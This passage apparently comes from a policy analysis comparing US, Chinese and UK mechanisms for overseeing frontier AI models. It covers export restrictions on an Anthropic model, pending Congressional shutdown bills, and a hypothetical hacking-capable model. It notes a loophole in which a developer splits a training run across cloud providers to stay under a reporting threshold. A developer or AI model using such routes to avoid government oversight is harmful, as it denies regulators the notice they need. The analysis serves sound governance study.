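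There was also reason to suspect that the June restrictions were politically motivated. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the restrictions as proof that he had been right to exclude Anthropic. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models.

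That doesn't prove the letter was retaliation. Amazon's findings concerned Anthropic's model, officials lifted the controls in under three weeks, and they soon asked OpenAI to be careful too. Officials mainly trying to punish Anthropic could have kept its best products offline for much longer. But because the department never published the evidence behind its decision, outsiders can't rule out a political motive.

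A threat encourages cooperation only if companies believe that cooperating will protect them. If Sacks is right that Anthropic ignored a reasonable request, the lesson for other developers is to fix problems quickly when officials ask. But if Anthropic tested the model with the government, received approval and then lost the product over a minor fault, they have reason to think that sharing a model early offers little protection. The House members asked whether officials had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to correct the problem. Other developers would need the answer to decide how much to trust the voluntary procedure.

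Carrying out the threat also causes problems for the government. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked it to lift the restrictions, and companies that had built Fable 5 into their software had to find and replace it. Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. The government could also lose the power altogether if it were defeated in court.

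The threat probably helps officials get early access to models from large companies that have government contracts, foreign customers and a lot to lose. But it is a poor way to get frank information about faults, because a developer that reports a serious weakness may give the government grounds to restrict its product and does not know what standard officials will apply.

### What Congress has proposed

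Anthropic itself had asked for a statute, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress had not passed one by the beginning of December 2026. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The FRONTIER Act is the closest proposal to a proper power to stop a model. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's survey of pending bills, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also require audits and incident reports, and it uses the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July, taking parts of a broader draft bill (Baeza Garcia,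 *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

| Proposal | What the government could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency | In the House, with Trahan revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Congressman Ted Lieu plans to push for it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bar the release of superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
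| Remote Access Security Act | Control foreigners' remote use of restricted American technology | Passed by the House in January, still pending in late June |

Unlike an export letter, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could cover American users as well as foreigners, and could stop training or internal use before a release. The secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which is at least a legal standard, though "imminent" could be hard to satisfy for a model whose danger is serious but uncertain.

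Trahan published a revision on 19 November that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The revision would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

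The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be more receptive to AI bills. Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. But bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

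They will also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In February, his White House told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

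## How would the same model have fared under each design?

Suppose a company decides in early 2024 to train a text model with 2×10^26 operations, twice the reporting threshold in Biden's order. After training, the company's own testers find that the model gives substantial help with cyberattacks. It can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them. The company still wants to offer it as a public chatbot.

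No developer is known to have trained a model this large by 1 March 2024, the date used for this comparison. The run would take about 58 days on 100,000 H100 chips at 40% use. The comparison starts with the case most favourable to each government, in which the developer, its chips and its customers are all in that government's country. An American company therefore faces the US order, a Chinese company the filing rules and a British company AISI.

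### Before launch

The American developer has to report first. The Commerce Department had sent out its survey five weeks earlier. Secretary Gina Raimondo said it required companies to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and to share the safety data. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants will have to warn the US government* noted that she did not say what officials might do with the information. Officials would at least know about the planned training run, and the security around it, before it began.

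A developer that refused to report would risk more than the Defense Production Act's modest fine and year in jail. Under the U.S. Code, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and a judge can hold a company in contempt if it defies an order to produce documents. But the court would only be enforcing a duty to report. The Act doesn't forbid training a dangerous model, so a judge would have no obvious basis for stopping the training run.

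The Chinese and British developers don't have to tell anyone about their plans. Article 7 of the Interim Measures, in AGORA's translation, does require a Chinese provider to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. But the rules on training cover only the data, and the CAC has no right to be told about a training run while it is happening.

Once training ends, the company's engineers can use the model internally, perhaps before the tests are complete. The American developer must report who holds the weights and how it protects them. That protection matters more after training, because anyone who stole the weights would have a hacking tool. China exempts internal use, and Britain has no rule on it.

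Once the testers find the fault, the American developer has to report it and what it has done about it. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) lists "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits" among the test results that companies must report. Officials can read the results, but the order gives them no right to run the model themselves. The Defense Production Act also lets the government inspect a company's "premises or property", which might include a model on its servers, but Biden's order did not use that power.

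The Chinese developer must test its model for the filing, using requirements that TC260 published the day before. These require providers to focus on risks such as malware but include no test for them. Suppose the developer puts 50 hacking requests into its sample of 1,000 risky questions, and the model helps with all of them. If it handles the other 950 properly, it scores 95% and passes comfortably. Officials might notice the problem when they try the model, but no published rule requires them to look for it.

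Of the three authorities, UK AISI would have been the most likely to measure the danger properly. A model this large would have been a high priority for testing, and AISI had already worked with the security company Trail of Bits to break a cyberattack into separate tasks and compare models with human experts on each. That work suggested that the models then in use could help a novice with a limited number of tasks. Testing the new model would presumably have produced a much more worrying result, but the British developer could have declined the test.

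### Release, and a fault found later

American officials disagreed about whether the reporting duty amounted to a permission requirement. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) quoted Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House energy and commerce committee, warning that it "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser, said the department disagreed. The order's text supports Khan. Axios also said the duty required sharing test results before release, but Section 4.2 sets no such deadline.

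Under the US reporting design, a developer could report that its model was good at hacking and launch it the next day. The Commerce Department could have tried an export-control letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline in 2026, but that power was not part of the reporting design.

The Chinese developer has to wait for a filing number before releasing the model to the public. If officials have spotted its dangerous hacking ability, they can send the model back for changes as often as they like. If they have missed it, the model may be released with official acceptance and that ability intact. The British developer decides for itself whether to release the model, whatever AISI has found.

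Suppose the model has been on sale for a month when criminals find a new jailbreak and use it to attack a hospital. Biden's order requires companies to report red-team results, but it doesn't clearly require them to report attacks by customers. The developer would have to disclose the weakness if it tested the jailbreak itself.

China's rules are much stronger at this point. Under Article 14, a provider that finds users breaking the law through its service must act against them, keep records and report to the authorities. It can warn users, limit what they can do or cut them off. If the provider refuses to correct a breach of the rules, officials can suspend the whole service. AISI could test the public chatbot without permission and help warn other hospitals, but it could not withdraw the product.

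| Stage | US reporting duty | Chinese filing | UK voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Developer must tell Commerce; only the developer can stop the plan | No duty to tell anyone; only the developer can stop the plan | No duty to tell anyone; only the developer can stop the plan |
| Training | Reports continue; only the developer can test or stop the run | Data rules apply, without notice to the CAC; only the developer can test or stop the run | AISI may test early versions if invited; only the developer can stop the run |
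| Internal use | Developer must report on custody and security of the weights; only the developer can test or stop | Exempt; only the developer can test or stop | AISI may test if invited; only the developer can stop |
| Testing | Developer must report the cyber findings; officials have no right to run tests | Developer must submit content tests; provincial and central offices can run their own | Developer may share findings; AISI may test if invited |
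| Release | No permission needed; only the developer can stop it | Developer must wait for a filing number; officials can withhold it | No permission needed; only the developer can stop it |
| Fault found later | Developer must report new red-team results; no power to suspend | Developer must report illegal use; officials can inspect and suspend | No duty to report; AISI can test the public service but not suspend it |
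| Cost of refusing | Up to $10,000, a year in jail or both, plus possible contempt of court | None before the filing; then no lawful launch, and possible suspension | None in law |

### Changing one fact at a time

If the developer keeps the model for its own staff, only the US government is entitled to know that the company has a powerful hacking tool. The developer's American obligations hardly change, since it must still report the training run, the security of the weights and the cyber findings. In China, it does not have to file at all, because it offers no public service. Testing by AISI remains voluntary, but the developer has less reason to invite it when there are no customers to reassure.

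Suppose instead that the developer publishes the weights. In the United States it still has to report its plans and test results, but a report on who possesses the weights is pointless once anyone can download them. The order gives officials no power to prevent publication.

In China, the outcome would depend on whether the developer also ran a public service. If it only published the files, the Interim Measures do not clearly require a filing. However, TC260's requirements call for any provider that builds on another company's foundation model to use one that has been filed, so other Chinese companies would find it hard to turn an unfiled model into a public product. That gives the developer a good commercial reason to file, but it does nothing to stop a criminal from running the model at home.

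Once the model's weights are public, AISI can test it without an invitation and remove its safeguards to see what it can do. Officials in Washington and Beijing could do the same. By then, though, none of them could contain any danger they found.

The third change keeps the developer in China but moves all its customers abroad. The company does not need a filing number, just as MiniMax does not need one for its overseas app Talkie. British and American officials can try the chatbot after launch, like anyone else, but have no right to information about it before then.

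The chips might give Washington some leverage. By 2024, export controls barred Chinese companies from buying the best American AI chips, though they could still rent computing power from abroad. Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that Chinese users could reach controlled chips through cloud companies without any formal oversight. The Commerce Department's draft rule on reporting foreign training runs (covered by Mobile World Live) would have narrowed this gap.

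The hypothetical model is large enough to trigger such a report. The order also told the department to cover foreign resellers of American cloud services, so the developer could not avoid the report by renting through a middleman. But the rule was still a draft in March 2024, and nobody yet had any obligations under it.

In the final case, the developer is American and the British government asks for the model. Commerce still receives its reports, while AISI gets only what the company chooses to share. Under the UK government's Bletchley statement, Britain could hope to receive American test results, but the Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule might limit what it gets. The rule makes no exception for allies, so British officials might need a decision by the president or the developer's consent to see the developer's report about the cyber risk.

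### Does location explain leverage better than law?

These changes suggest that a government's leverage may instead come from having the companies, chips and customers on its territory, and that the form of its rules may matter much less.

The supply of computing power is good evidence for this view. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each nuclear-related good under export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. A government with power over one of those AI suppliers can affect developers far beyond its borders.

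Cloud computing gives the host government even finer control than chip exports do, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run, while an exported chip cannot be recalled. Egan and Heim report that most cloud providers are in the United States and must follow US law. They also cite a proposal by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman that Washington restrict use of the most advanced American chips to companies that meet minimum safety standards.

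A government's leverage also depends on where a developer's customers are. China can make even Apple wait because Apple wants to sell phones there. In the hypothetical case, the Chinese filing gives China no leverage once all the developer's customers are abroad. Britain's experience with Mythos 5.1 fits this pattern, since AISI had the skills to test the model but the company and its first customers were American. On this view, the United States would still have had more leverage than Britain if the two had swapped laws in 2023.

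The best argument against this explanation is that leverage can change without anything moving. If the hypothetical Chinese developer keeps its model for internal use, the company, its engineers and its chips stay where they are, but the wording of Article 2 means the CAC can no longer require a filing. A public chatbot in Shanghai needs a filing number even if an internal-use model in the same building, which doesn't need one, is more dangerous.

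Recent American history supports the same conclusion. The leading developers were in the United States before October 2023, and most stayed there as the rules changed. Belfield says that before that date, governments usually learned of new models from public announcements or when a company volunteered the information. Biden's order gave officials a right to be told. Trump removed that right in January 2025 because he considered it too burdensome, according to CIO Dive, and then looked for a new role for the government after Mythos alarmed his advisers.

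Britain also has a leading developer, Google DeepMind. That may help explain why DeepMind was a partial exception in the access dispute of April 2024. But no British law gave AISI a right to see DeepMind's models.

Location better explains which governments could gain leverage, but the rules mostly determined when they learned about a risk and what they could do about it. Britain could not have expected a copy of the US order to bind companies in California. Without the order, though, Washington could have had the same companies, chips and cloud providers in 2024 and known nothing about the hypothetical model until launch day.

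The advantage of location can also shrink. Egan and Heim warn that a complete ban on Chinese use of American cloud services would drive customers away from American companies and push China to build its own supply. Belfield's argument depends on the best models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. If developers can get the same abilities from far fewer chips, control over the largest data centres will matter less.

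### Reports, tests and a power to stop

In the hypothetical case, each government lacks something that another has. American officials read about the model's hacking ability but cannot hold back the launch. The UK's AISI could confirm the danger but might not get access to the model. Chinese officials can hold back the launch but may not discover the hacking ability.

The designs could therefore work as parts of one system. A regulator would learn from a report which model to look at and when it will be ready. Tests would show what the model can do, and someone with the power to stop it could act on the result. Even if notice of the hypothetical model's 58-day run arrived only on the first day, testers would have about two months to prepare. They could build a simulated company network for the model to attack, examine an early version halfway through the run and finish their work before the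 developer's planned launch.

Belfield sets out how existing rules could grow into such a system. Companies would give notice before a large training run, and later would also have to submit a risk assessment. The assessment would resemble the safety case for a nuclear power station, in which the operator has to argue, with evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually have to approve the riskiest runs in advance, then decide after independent tests whether the developer could release the finished model.

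Under the full version of this plan, the hypothetical developer would have to predict before training how good its model might become at hacking, and explain how it would keep the weights safe. This would close the internal-use loophole, because the developer would need the first approval before it had a model to use. After seeing the test results, regulators could demand better safeguards before release.

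Such a system also needs a way to catch companies that don't report. Performing 2×10^26 operations would take a single H100 about 139 million hours at 40% utilization. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so Egan and Heim propose that these companies use their records to spot customers whose training passes a threshold.

A customer could get around a simple version of this check. The developer could train the model halfway with one cloud company, then copy the weights to another and finish there. Each company would see exactly 10^26 operations, which is not "greater than" the threshold in Biden's order. Egan and Heim therefore say that providers would have to cooperate with one another and with the government. A developer with its own data centre has no cloud provider to report it, so Belfield suggests inspections and automatic checks on random chips to detect undeclared runs.

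### What a combined system would cost

Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what it takes to develop a frontier model, but gives no figures. That is plausible for the paperwork, because only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs, they do one or two a year, and they already assess the risks before committing the money.

Delay could cost far more. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour per H100, the hypothetical training run would cost about $278 million in computing time. If the company's 100,000 chips sat idle for 30 days while it waited for permission to start, that would cost another $144 million. Most developers would use the chips for other work in the meantime, so the real loss would be smaller, but it could still easily exceed the cost of the paperwork.

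Arguments about delay have already shaped US policy. CIO Dive reports that technology executives and some of Trump's advisers objected to the 90-day review in a draft of his June 2026 order. The final version calls for a review of no more than 30 days. The hypothetical model would probably qualify for that review, but its developer could refuse it.

Holding back a model that is good at hacking also hinders defenders. UK AISI acknowledged in 2024 that the same skill helps them find and repair flaws. If regulators kept the hypothetical model from everyone for three months, hospitals and software companies couldn't use it to fix their systems during that time. A regulator might reduce this harm by letting selected defenders use the model first, but it would then have to decide who counts as a defender.

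Regulators would also have to decide how specific to make the rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier models safely, and adding more specific rules as knowledge improves. A fixed pass mark for hacking ability would be easier to enforce, but it could soon be out of date and encourage developers to prepare for the test. Principles adapt better but are more expensive to enforce, and Schuett and colleagues pair them with close oversight and an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise. If a government gave a small, inexperienced office the power to stop models, it would delay them without adding much protection.

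Belfield proposes that companies that refuse to take part lose access to advanced chips. An American developer could not train its next model without them, so this would hurt it far more than a $10,000 fine. But Britain doesn't control the supply of those chips, so it would need American help to enforce the penalty. The penalty would also have little effect on a Chinese developer that the US has already barred from buying them.
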